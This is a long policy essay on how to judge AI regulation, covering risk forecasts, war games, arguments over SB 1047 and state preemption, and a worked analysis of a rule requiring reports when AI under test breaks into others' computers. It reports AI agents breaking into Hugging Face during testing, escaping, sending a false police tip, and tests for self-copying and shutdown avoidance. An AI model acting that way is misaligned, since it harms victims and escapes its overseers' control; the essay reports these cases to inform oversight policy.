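It would be easier to estimate how much AI risk a rule removes if forecasters agreed on how large the risk is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 attempt to narrow the disagreement between 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned specialists. They spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in an earlier and larger tournament also barely moved either side.

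Both groups thought powerful AI was possible and put the chance of it by 2100 at about 90%. Each could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger, which is partly a disagreement about regulation.

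One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Evidence that arrives before a legislature has to vote is therefore unlikely to bring people to agree on how large the risk is.

Legislators may not need to know whether the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% or 0.12%. If existential catastrophe means extinction, the earlier $10 billion audit rule would repay its cost at either estimate if it removed 1% of the risk. People who hold either estimate should oppose the audits if they expect them to add to the risk. For this decision, a forecast of the audits' effect is more useful than another estimate of the total risk.

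### How good are the forecasters?

People have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most but expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

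Forecasts over a shorter period were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. According to Todd, forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on total employment or economic output by now.

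AI systems have become good forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, after leading by 20 points a year earlier. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another set of questions, though its human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up, citing the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost gone by spring 2026. Good Judgment also has an interest in the answer, because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

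Good Judgment's better point is that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved within about five months. Forecasters on such questions soon learn where they went wrong and can often look up how frequently similar events have happened. Someone predicting how an AI law will affect the risk of extinction can do neither.

The laboratory study gives some evidence that skill at short-term forecasting doesn't carry over easily to estimating the risk of an outbreak. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately still disagreed greatly about the yearly risk. The middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, so picking out the best short-term forecasters didn't produce a reliable figure.

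Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and argue that forecasts of extinction are no use to governments. Their objection is strong against a single figure for extinction risk, but weaker against forecasts of a rule's early effects. Before passing a reporting law, for example, a legislature could ask for forecasts of how many incidents companies would report in the first year and how many an agency would investigate. People and AI systems have a track record on questions like these, and the forecasts could soon be checked against the results.

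### War games

In a policy war game, people play companies, regulators and foreign governments, and respond to events and to one another. This can reveal moves that a forecaster would not think to ask about. If a 2025 game about SB 53 had included AI agents that escaped but hurt nobody, the person playing the company's lawyer would probably have noticed that the law didn't require the company to report the escape. Legislators could then have fixed the gap before the break-in at Hugging Face.

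Games can also show whether officials know their jobs. In 2019 the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic beginning in China. It exposed confusion about which agency was in charge and how states would get supplies. Both problems returned with Covid-19 a few months later, so finding a weakness does not guarantee that anyone will correct it.

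Researchers have already applied the method to AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI. They reported that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding disaster. These are useful hypotheses, but they partly reflect the rules of the game and the people who chose to play it.

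For the same reason, the share of games that end in a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome. Suppose companies evade a licensing law in seven games out of ten. Even if the games were a random sample of possible futures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The games are not a random sample, because the organisers choose the starting point, decide which moves succeed and often invite similar people each time. Players also lose nothing if their imaginary company collapses, so they may take more risks than a real executive would.

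The organisers clearly influenced the result of Millennium Challenge 2002, an American military exercise. Paul Van Riper, a retired general who commanded the opposing side, sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side then won. The first result exposed a serious weakness, though neither result was an estimate of who would win a real war.

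Military planners can use such a discovery even when they dispute its probability because, as RAND points out, they prepare for plausible events that would have serious consequences. A legislature could close a loophole on the same basis if doing so was cheap. If closing it required something as costly as licensing, legislators would still need to forecast how often companies would use the loophole.

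## How can an ideological argument be told from an evidential one?

Forecasts and war games help only people who would change their minds if the results went against them. Amalthea called Tabarrok's 2024 post "mostly ideological", partly because it didn't read like the work of someone willing to do that. People on both sides make this accusation, usually without defining "ideological".

Someone arguing from evidence names a rule, explains how it would cause its effects, and identifies a finding that would count against their conclusion. Someone arguing from ideology draws their conclusion from a general view of government, markets or technology, so they could reach it without reading the rule.

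A general view can be a fair summary of past evidence. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes politics as a brutal battle between interest groups in which the public interest matters little. Someone who reached this view by studying many regulators has good reason to expect more of the same. But they would be wrong to judge the next rule on that basis alone, because it may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter. Callander also treats AI regulation as a race between policymakers and a growing industry that is becoming an interest group. This claim can be tested, for example by checking whether laws passed early in an industry's life are stricter than later ones.

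Five questions help to tell the two kinds of argument apart:

1. Does the author name a specific rule?
2. Does the author judge the baseline as harshly as the rule?
3. Does the author state the costs of their own position?
4. Would opposite evidence change the verdict?
5. Does the author keep facts and values apart?

The third question resembles a test in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, which says that people who propose an AI policy without considering its downsides are probably producing something closer to propaganda. The test is reasonable, but it should also apply to people who oppose a policy without considering its benefits. The post has four stories in which regulation does harm and none in which it helps.

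The questions work better on claims than on authors. A post in the newsletter From the New World blames a forecast of AI disaster on "severe mental illness", which is an insult rather than an argument. The same post cites Rinehart's estimate that one federal reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, which people can check. It then describes a scenario in which dozens of such rules apply to tens of thousands of companies. Winter and Bullock expected what appears to be the same rule to cover about five companies.

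### Tabarrok's post

The table sorts the main claims in Tabarrok's post.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments neglect long-term and foreign harm | General | Public debt fits this, but the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer doesn't |
| Governments ignore solutions to global warming such as a carbon tax | Testable | Wrong as stated, since Sweden has had a carbon tax since 1991 |
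| No government will consider rules on misalignment | Testable | Wrong by the end of August 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that act on their own |
| Rules for companies won't stop governments from racing to build military AI | Testable | The FRONTIER Act's exemption for lawful federal activity fits this |
| Government control will speed up the worst uses of AI relative to the rest | Testable in principle | Nobody has measured it |
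| Environmental review exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind | Testable | Wrong as stated |
| Many AI safety proposals work like environmental permits | Testable | True of licensing, but not of disclosure laws such as SB 53 |
| AI campaigners shouldn't expect to do much better than the environmentalists of the 1970s | General | Depends on which environmental law one looks at |

Most of these claims are testable, so "mostly ideological" is a little harsh. But Tabarrok concludes that government involvement will probably make the most dangerous parts of AI worse, and that conclusion depends mainly on the first claim. He could be wrong about carbon taxes and oil wells and still reach it.

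It is also hard to say what would change his mind. A rule that fails confirms his view of government, and if campaigners get exactly the law they want, he expects governments to turn it to other purposes later. To make that prediction testable, he would need to say how often this happens and how soon.

The last claim in the table shows why one example isn't enough. Tabarrok suggests that AI campaigners could reasonably hope to achieve at most what the environmental movement did, and then judges that movement by one law. Congress also passed a much stronger Clean Air Act in 1970. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that federal air pollution rules had produced about $22 trillion in benefits by 1990 and cost about $0.5 trillion. The agency was evaluating its own work, but the rules would have been worthwhile even if it had overstated the benefits tenfold.

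Tabarrok admits that companies' incentives are far from perfect and that competition may push AI forward too fast. But he asks only supporters of regulation to prove their case, and gives no reason to believe that companies left alone will avoid a disaster.

Tabarrok does better on values, because he accepts for the sake of argument that slowing AI down would be good and then argues that government control would still fail. This is more useful to people who fear AI than telling them to care about something else. In later replies, he also accepted that his claim was about what governments do by default.

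### A senator's letter

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended it in July 2024 against criticism from two investment firms, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. His letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), easily passes the first test because it is about one bill and readers can check most of its claims against the bill's text.

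It fails the third test because Wiener doesn't mention any cost of the bill. He also generalises, writing that people always predict Californian regulation will drive companies away and "It never works out that way". His evidence is that California's technology industry has kept growing despite strict privacy and climate laws, and that San Francisco recovered after people had written it off. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that Tesla and part of Hewlett-Packard had moved their headquarters to Texas, and that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Neither side separated the effect of regulation from the effects of taxes, house prices or the business cycle.

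Wiener scrutinises the baseline closely, as an evidential argument requires, but this exposes a difficulty in his case. He says the bill would cost the large AI companies little because they had already promised to do the safety tests. If they would have kept that promise without the bill, the bill would also have achieved little. He answers that voluntary promises may weaken as leaders change and competition grows. This is plausible, but the bill's benefit then depends on how likely the promises are to weaken, and he gives no estimate.

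Other supporters of regulation make claims as general as Tabarrok's. Abiri argues that national security requires stronger regulatory frameworks. Nobody can test that claim without first specifying a framework.

### Doomed worlds

Kokotajlo argued for regulation in 2024 on the grounds that worlds without it are even more doomed. Herd described a more extreme version, without endorsing it, in which many LessWrong readers think the situation is so desperate that it would make sense to gamble on any change at all. This version fails the first test completely, because it supports a subsidy for the most reckless company as much as it supports a moratorium, since either would change something.

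Ngo answered Kokotajlo by quoting Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked on AI safety. Garrabrant tells people who think everything is doomed to "try not to mess anything up". If they are right, humanity will probably lose no matter what they do. Most of the remaining hope comes from the chance that they are wrong, and in that case their gambles could do great harm.

Suppose someone is 90% confident in a bleak view that gives humanity a 5% chance of survival, and 10% confident in a hopeful view that gives it a 90% chance. Their overall estimate is 13.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from the hopeful view. A drastic rule would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 6% if the bleak view is right, but lower it from 90% to 75% if the hopeful view is right. The overall chance would fall to 12.9%, so even this pessimist should oppose the rule. They should support it only if it added more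 than about 1.7 percentage points in the bleak case.

Garrabrant's reply is therefore a good argument against gambles that would barely help if the pessimists are right. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that would help a lot in that case, or one that would do little damage if they are wrong, such as a duty to report incidents. Garrabrant was also warning against unilateral action, and a law that a legislature debates and passes is less unilateral than most things an activist could do.

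Kokotajlo objected that Ngo's principle would rule out many sensible things, such as surgery on a patient likely to die without it. The comparison is fair, but surgeons have evidence about which operations help. Kokotajlo made the case evidential by naming specific reporting rules and explaining what they would achieve.

### The SB 1047 campaign

The bill changed several times during the debate, so some claims were closer to the truth when people made them than by the end. The table compares four claims from each side with the version that passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

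| Side | Claim | The bill as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | False. A senior officer had to sign a compliance statement, but not under penalty of perjury |
| Opponents | Anyone who modifies a covered model in any way is subject to the law | False. Developers' duties applied to people who modified a model only if they spent more than $10 million on further training |
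| Opponents | Developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that didn't exist | False. They had to "consider" applicable guidance |
| Opponents | The original developer would be liable when others misused its model | Partly true. Its duty of reasonable care extended to copies that other people had modified |
| Supporters | The bill covers only models that cost over $100 million to train | Mostly true. It also covered some models made by spending over $10 million on further training of a covered model |
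| Supporters | The duty to be able to shut a model down applies only to models the developer controls | True |
| Supporters | The state can sue only if a catastrophe occurs | False. It could sue over any violation |
| Supporters | The bill applies to any developer doing business in California | Unclear. The definition of a developer doesn't mention California |

Y Combinator made the claim about jail in a letter it organised for start-up founders, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The claim had some basis, because a version of the bill described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* required developers to state under penalty of perjury, before training a model, whether it could have hazardous capabilities. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest developer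 who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful complaint, accepting that perjury must be wilful but fearing that company officers would have to make difficult judgements about risk under threat of prosecution.

The article *Lies and deception* rightly calls the claim about jail "flatly untrue". It also accuses Andreessen Horowitz of lying to avoid regulation. Nobody can check that accusation by reading the bill, because it depends on what the firm believed.

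The start-ups' fear that the bill would cover them also made more sense at first. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, defined covered models by computing power, and Wiener says he added the $100 million threshold to protect start-ups. In August, Andreessen Horowitz complained that the clause on further training set no minimum cost, but the bill that passed included one.

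Two of the opponents' claims came from members of Congress. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) warned in a letter that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them. That is a forecast, but the legal concern behind it was partly justified. Another congressional letter claimed that the bill made federal testing guidance compulsory, which *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters' reply, correctly denied.

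Wiener's claim about lawsuits was the supporters' most serious error. Under the bill that passed, the attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation, and to impose penalties if the violation injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state would therefore not have had to wait for a catastrophe before suing. Wiener's mistake understated the bill's burden, which the opponents' mistakes overstated.

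Checking the bill's text can show which speakers had read it carefully, which is some guide to how far to trust them on questions that are harder to check. It can't resolve the main disagreement, over whether the bill would have made AI safer or driven developers away.

### The $600 billion estimate

Similar problems affect a more recent argument about whether Congress should override state AI laws. The technology trade association CCIA estimates in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that overriding them would be worth $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster economic growth.

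CCIA takes its growth figure from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, which expects AI to make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. CCIA's table shows an economy of $43.9 trillion in 2035 if the state laws remain and $44.6 trillion if Congress overrides them, a difference of 1.5%. CCIA has therefore credited the federal law with the entire benefit of AI. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy while states could still regulate it, but CCIA itself predicts that state laws would merely slow adoption.

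The other $39 billion, from cheaper government contracts, rests on the assumption that a single national standard would increase AI adoption by 20%. If the same 20% applied to the wider economy, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion instead of $561 billion. CCIA offers no evidence for the 20%, and it doesn't subtract any harm the state laws would have prevented.

CCIA also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and warns that each state could add two or three a year, all in conflict with one another. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, found that only 33 of the 276 state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 had rules specifically for companies that develop or use AI, and those 33 came from 12 states. Many of the others dealt with state budgets, deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that state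 legislators have turned to narrower bills after governors blocked broader ones.

A few laws can still be expensive. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, point out that a company that operates nationally has to meet the strictest state's requirements. Hayden also goes beyond the evidence by treating the laws as a guide to what Americans want. Legislatures often pass laws that most voters have never heard of.

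The Chamber's own figures have a different weakness. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, assumed that Colorado's AI law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, to show what a small burden could do to the state's economy. With that assumption, its model gave a loss of about 40,000 jobs in 2030. Crenshaw and Richards present the assumption as a finding when they write that the institute "projects" a 1% fall in productivity, and they scale it up to 713,000 jobs nationally. In June 2026 an opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), still cited another of the institute's figures, a loss of $5.5 billion, as "one estimate".

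*How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* discusses a study that estimates the cost of a set of Californian privacy rules, some of which cover automated decisions. The study gives a separate cost for each rule, and its estimated total is about $3.4 billion in the first year and roughly $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion a year after that. The post still objects to the way the study averaged its low, medium and high scenarios. This argument is much more productive than an ideological one, because both sides can see which number they disagree about.

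### Motivated reasoning about numbers

People are less likely to notice errors like CCIA's when they agree with the conclusion. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in a study of 1,111 Americans that they first released in 2013. Some participants saw made-up results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

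Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream looks effective because the largest number in the results, 223, is the number of users who got better. Most participants got this wrong, though people who were good with numbers did better.

Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as results from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. These participants were more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their political side, by 45 percentage points among those who were best with numbers and by 25 points among those who were worse. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, working through the numbers when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

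Later research has cast doubt on the claim about skill. Emil Persson and colleagues did not clearly reproduce it in a preregistered replication in 2021, and in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The more basic finding, that people are less critical of evidence that suits them, has held up better. Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments in 2019 and found that liberals and conservatives showed this bias to about the same extent. People who argue about AI regulation probably show it too.

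A 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston suggests a remedy. They gave people studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Asking participants to be fair made little difference, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result largely removed the bias. Someone who likes CCIA's estimate would probably spot the mistake at once if they imagined a consumer group crediting state laws with all the growth from AI, on the grounds that nobody would trust AI without those laws.

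### Money and careers

Most people who know a lot about AI regulation have something to gain from one side. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies. CFO Dive mentioned that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google when it reported the $600 billion estimate.

Supporters of regulation have interests too. Many AI safety organisations depend on grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He had also co-founded a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained from compulsory audits. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out. People who have spent years warning about AI also have reputations to protect, as does a senator whose name the press has attached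 to a bill.

Some people act against their financial interest. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though this seemed likely to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal is strong evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong about what a law would do.

Disclosure tells readers where to look for errors, but it can also make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if this incentive was secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the difference.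 Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate.

Disclosure also misses biases that don't come from money. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and people who already distrust government are more likely to join free-market think tanks.

Publishing a calculation protects readers better than disclosing clients does. CCIA's list of clients is a good reason to check its estimate, but readers can find the error only because CCIA also published the figures behind it.

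## What would a full analysis of one rule contain?

To make the whole case for or against an AI rule as easy to check as CCIA's estimate, an analyst would need to publish:

1. the text of the rule
2. the baseline, including duties that already exist
3. each step by which the rule would lower risk, with a range and a source
4. the cost of complying
5. who might evade the rule, and how the regulator would find out
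6. side effects that could add risk
7. results for short and long timelines, and for fast and slow takeoff
8. a comparison with doing nothing and with a stricter rule
9. value judgements, kept apart from the rest
10. findings that would reverse the verdict
11. a date for reviewing the rule
12. the interests of the people involved
13. a critique by someone who expects the opposite answer

The example rule requires prompt reporting when an AI system under test gets into someone else's computers without permission, even if nobody is harmed. Each input to the analysis is labelled as measured (counted), estimated (calculated from data) or assumed (chosen for the example). Any result that depends on an assumed number is also labelled as assumed. Deadlines and fines need no label because they are terms of the rule.

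### The text

The closest bill is the U.S. *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in June. Developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about several kinds of dangerous behaviour, including a model's attempts to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges". The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production use and would not behave similarly if it were. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so under the bill its lawyers could have tried to claim this exemption. Their case would have been weak, since nobody designed the test to make the agents attack a real company, but clearer wording would prevent the dispute.

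OpenAI's own proposal has no such exception. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model under development or evaluation gets round another organisation's security controls without authorisation. For the duty to apply, the model must also "materially access, alter, or destroy" protected systems or confidential information. The notice goes to the victim instead of the government, and the proposal sets no deadline or penalty. Such omissions are common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only three reporting provisions that state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

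The rule in this example therefore combines OpenAI's trigger and notice to victims with the bill's seven-day report to Commerce, fines of up to $2 million a day and limits on how governments may use the reports.

The rule's trigger is narrow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The rule would probably not cover this incident, because the model seems to have used an ordinary form without bypassing any security controls.

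### The baseline

| Existing duty or practice | Does it cover a break-in during testing that injures nobody? |
|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Only in rare cases, such as deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe |
| Federal securities rules | Only if a listed company decides that the incident matters to investors |
| State data breach laws | Only if it exposes certain personal information |
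| EU AI Act | Possibly, but the definition is uncertain |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Yes, but no statute requires it |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Yes, but it is voluntary |

The entries on securities and data breaches come from Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*.

The baseline changed so quickly that an analyst who finished describing it in September would have had to redo the work in October. In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella concluded that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly. About three weeks later, the White House's new AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published within another week, NIST, NSA and CISA asked developers to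 notify the government when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls.

Companies also share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about flaws and threats, but says it is unclear how they use it.

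Suppose that without a new law, developers would tell the government about 60% of the break-ins they notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all announced escapes last summer, which suggests the share would be high. But OpenAI did not tell European regulators about every incident, and companies may become less open as public attention fades.

### From a report to a lower risk

A report makes people safer only if someone uses it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses such as preventing repeat incidents, discovering new risks and checking whether safeguards work. The harm in this analysis is human extinction caused by AI in the next five years, and the table estimates how much of that risk the rule would remove.

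| Step | Best guess | Range | Kind and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer notices the break-in | 70% | 40–90% | Assumed, from a few mixed cases |
| The rule adds to the share of noticed break-ins that developers report | 25 points | 5–50 points | Assumed, bearing in mind the clinical trials that broke their reporting law (almost 55%, measured) |
| Officials or other developers act on the report | 30% | 10–60% | Assumed, with no record to draw on |
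| Share of the extinction risk that would give this kind of warning | 30% | 5–50% | Assumed, with no data |
| Cut in that share of the risk if someone acts | 15% | 5–30% | Assumed, with no data |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.24% of the risk. The lowest values give 0.0005% and the highest 4%. All five guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end, but even a much narrower range would be wide.

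The cases behind the first row are discouraging. OpenAI learned of the July break-in from its victim. Hoefer reports that another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that the company noticed only in late September. The true rate of detection may be lower, because these cases exclude any that nobody found.

The table assumes one break-in before each disaster. If there were three, and developers noticed and reported each one independently, the government would hear of at least one 80% of the time without the rule and 93% with it. The gain would be 13 points, compared with 17.5 for a single break-in. The rule is therefore less useful if warnings are common, because some would reach the government without it.

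### Cost and evasion

| Item | Figure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a year, from all developers | 10–100 | Assumed |
| Hours of work per report | 200–1,140 | Assumed, though the upper figure is Rinehart's estimate for a different federal reporting rule |
| Cost of an hour's work | $200–300 | Assumed |
| Government staff | $5 million a year | Assumed |

Together these come to between $27 million and $196 million over five years. With the same value of a statistical life as in the earlier audit example (estimated), even someone who puts the five-year risk of extinction at 0.01% (assumed) should value the best-guess cut in that risk at about $1 billion. If every step took its lowest value, the benefit for that person would be about $2 million, which is less than the rule costs. For someone who puts the risk at 5% (assumed), the lowest values still give a benefit of $1.1 billion, so the cost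 of compliance hardly matters.

The easiest way to evade the rule is to avoid monitoring tests, which the bill doesn't require, because the seven days begin when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something has happened. Lehane wants a law to require monitoring, which would close much of this gap but cost far more than writing reports. A developer could also argue that its model's access wasn't "material", and a developer with no business in the United States could ignore the rule.

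Commerce could check for missing reports by asking victims and outside researchers to report break-ins too, then comparing their list with the developers'. Suppose outsiders find 12 break-ins, developers report 20, and eight appear on both lists. Developers reported eight of the 12 that outsiders found, or two-thirds. If that share holds generally, there were 20 ÷ ⅔ = 30 break-ins, and developers failed to report ten. The true total is probably higher, because a break-in that a victim can easily spot is also easier for the developer to spot.

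### Side effects

The rule could lead developers to monitor their systems less carefully. On the best guesses, the government hears of 42% of break-ins without the rule (70% × 60%) and 59.5% with it (70% × 85%). If developers monitored less because of the rule and noticed fewer than about 49% of break-ins, the government would hear of fewer than it does without the rule. Even a smaller drop in monitoring would do harm, because a developer can't repair a failure it hasn't noticed.

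Companies may also be reluctant to report candidly. Hoefer points out that an honest report, which explains what failed and when engineers knew, is also useful to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. To address this, Moran's bill keeps reports out of court cases against the company. It also bars governments from using the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Agencies may still use reports to prevent risks to national security or public safety. These limits should encourage fuller reports, but they might stop officials from using a report to justify stricter rules for the company that sent it, which is one of the main reasons to want reports.

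The reports would also contain information about how AI systems break into computers, which both thieves and governments could use. The bill lets Commerce share the reports with intelligence agencies, so Tabarrok could reasonably fear that the reports would help the state find the models best suited to attacking other countries.

Nobody has data on how much risk these effects would add. If we assume they raise the extinction risk by 0 to 1%, the rule's overall effect could be anything from a 1% increase in that risk to a 4% cut. If we take 0.05% as the best guess for the increase, which is also an assumption, the rule would cut the risk by about 0.19% overall.

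### Timelines and takeoff

Suppose Congress takes six months to pass the rule. Moran's bill then gives Commerce 180 days to decide which models it covers, so reports would begin about a year from now. In a fast takeoff, officials would have less time to act and fewer disasters would give this kind of warning, so both steps fall from 30% to 10% in the table (assumed).

| Median wait for powerful AI | Chance that the rule is in time | Cut in risk, slow takeoff | Cut in risk, fast takeoff |
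|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 0.12% | 0.013% |
| 10 years | 93% | 0.22% | 0.024% |

Takeoff speed makes far more difference here than timelines. These figures leave out the rule's side effects. If those add 0.05% to the risk in either kind of takeoff while the rule is in force, the rule is helpful in a slow takeoff and slightly harmful in a fast one. Someone should then support it unless they are more than about 89% sure that takeoff will be fast.

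### Doing nothing, or doing more

The figures so far compare the rule with doing nothing new. An analyst could also compare it with a stricter rule, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran sponsored with Representative Ted Lieu in July. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Act would make top AI companies report incidents and build the means to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to shut down or slow a model that the government considered too dangerous.

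Suppose this power doubles the cut in risk when someone acts on a report, from 15% to 30%. It would also apply to incidents that companies already report voluntarily. But companies would have more to lose by reporting, so suppose they report 70% of the break-ins they notice, instead of 85%. The stricter law would then remove about 0.76% of the risk, three times as much as the reporting duty.

If fear of a shutdown reduced reporting to below 42.5%, the stricter law would do less good than the reporting duty. Below 30%, the stricter law would be worse than doing nothing. These thresholds leave out the harm from mistaken shutdowns, which could be large if a hospital or power company relied on the model.

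### The verdict and what would reverse it

On these figures, the reporting duty is worth passing, preferably with a duty to monitor tests. The shutdown law might be even better, but that depends on how companies would behave under the threat of a shutdown, which nobody has measured.

People who accept every number could still disagree about some questions of value:

- How much should the lives of foreigners count?
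- Does an organisation have a right to know that an AI system broke into its computers, even if telling it makes nobody safer?
- Should the public be able to read the reports, which Moran's bill would keep secret?
- Is it fair to stop a court from using a company's own report against it?

Three findings from the first year would count against the rule. Outsiders might discover a growing share of break-ins before developers did, which would suggest that companies were looking less. The comparison of lists might show that developers reported no larger a share than before. Commerce might also do nothing with the reports. If each report had a 30% chance of leading to action, ten in a row would lead to none only about 3% of the time. The rule would also become nearly pointless if the White House or enough states made the same duty binding.

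Moran's bill has no review date. The July House version of the FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years, which is too slow for anyone who expects powerful AI in 2027. A first review one year after reporting begins would allow time for some of these findings to appear.

### Interests and a hostile critique

The analysts would list their own employers, funders and investments, as well as the interests of the people who proposed the rule. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and California is suing the company over the July break-in. OpenAI's trigger leaves out escapes that never reach another organisation, although the company says it supports federal reporting of other serious incidents and is working out which ones. But the idea didn't come only from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that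 Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier.

Developers also disagree with each other. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the law Anthropic wants would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake.

Someone who expected the rule to do harm could make three strong criticisms. One is that the 0.24% estimate looks scientific but comes from five assumed numbers, so a different analyst could have got almost any small figure. This is correct, and the estimate is useful mainly because it lets the critic say which of those numbers is wrong.

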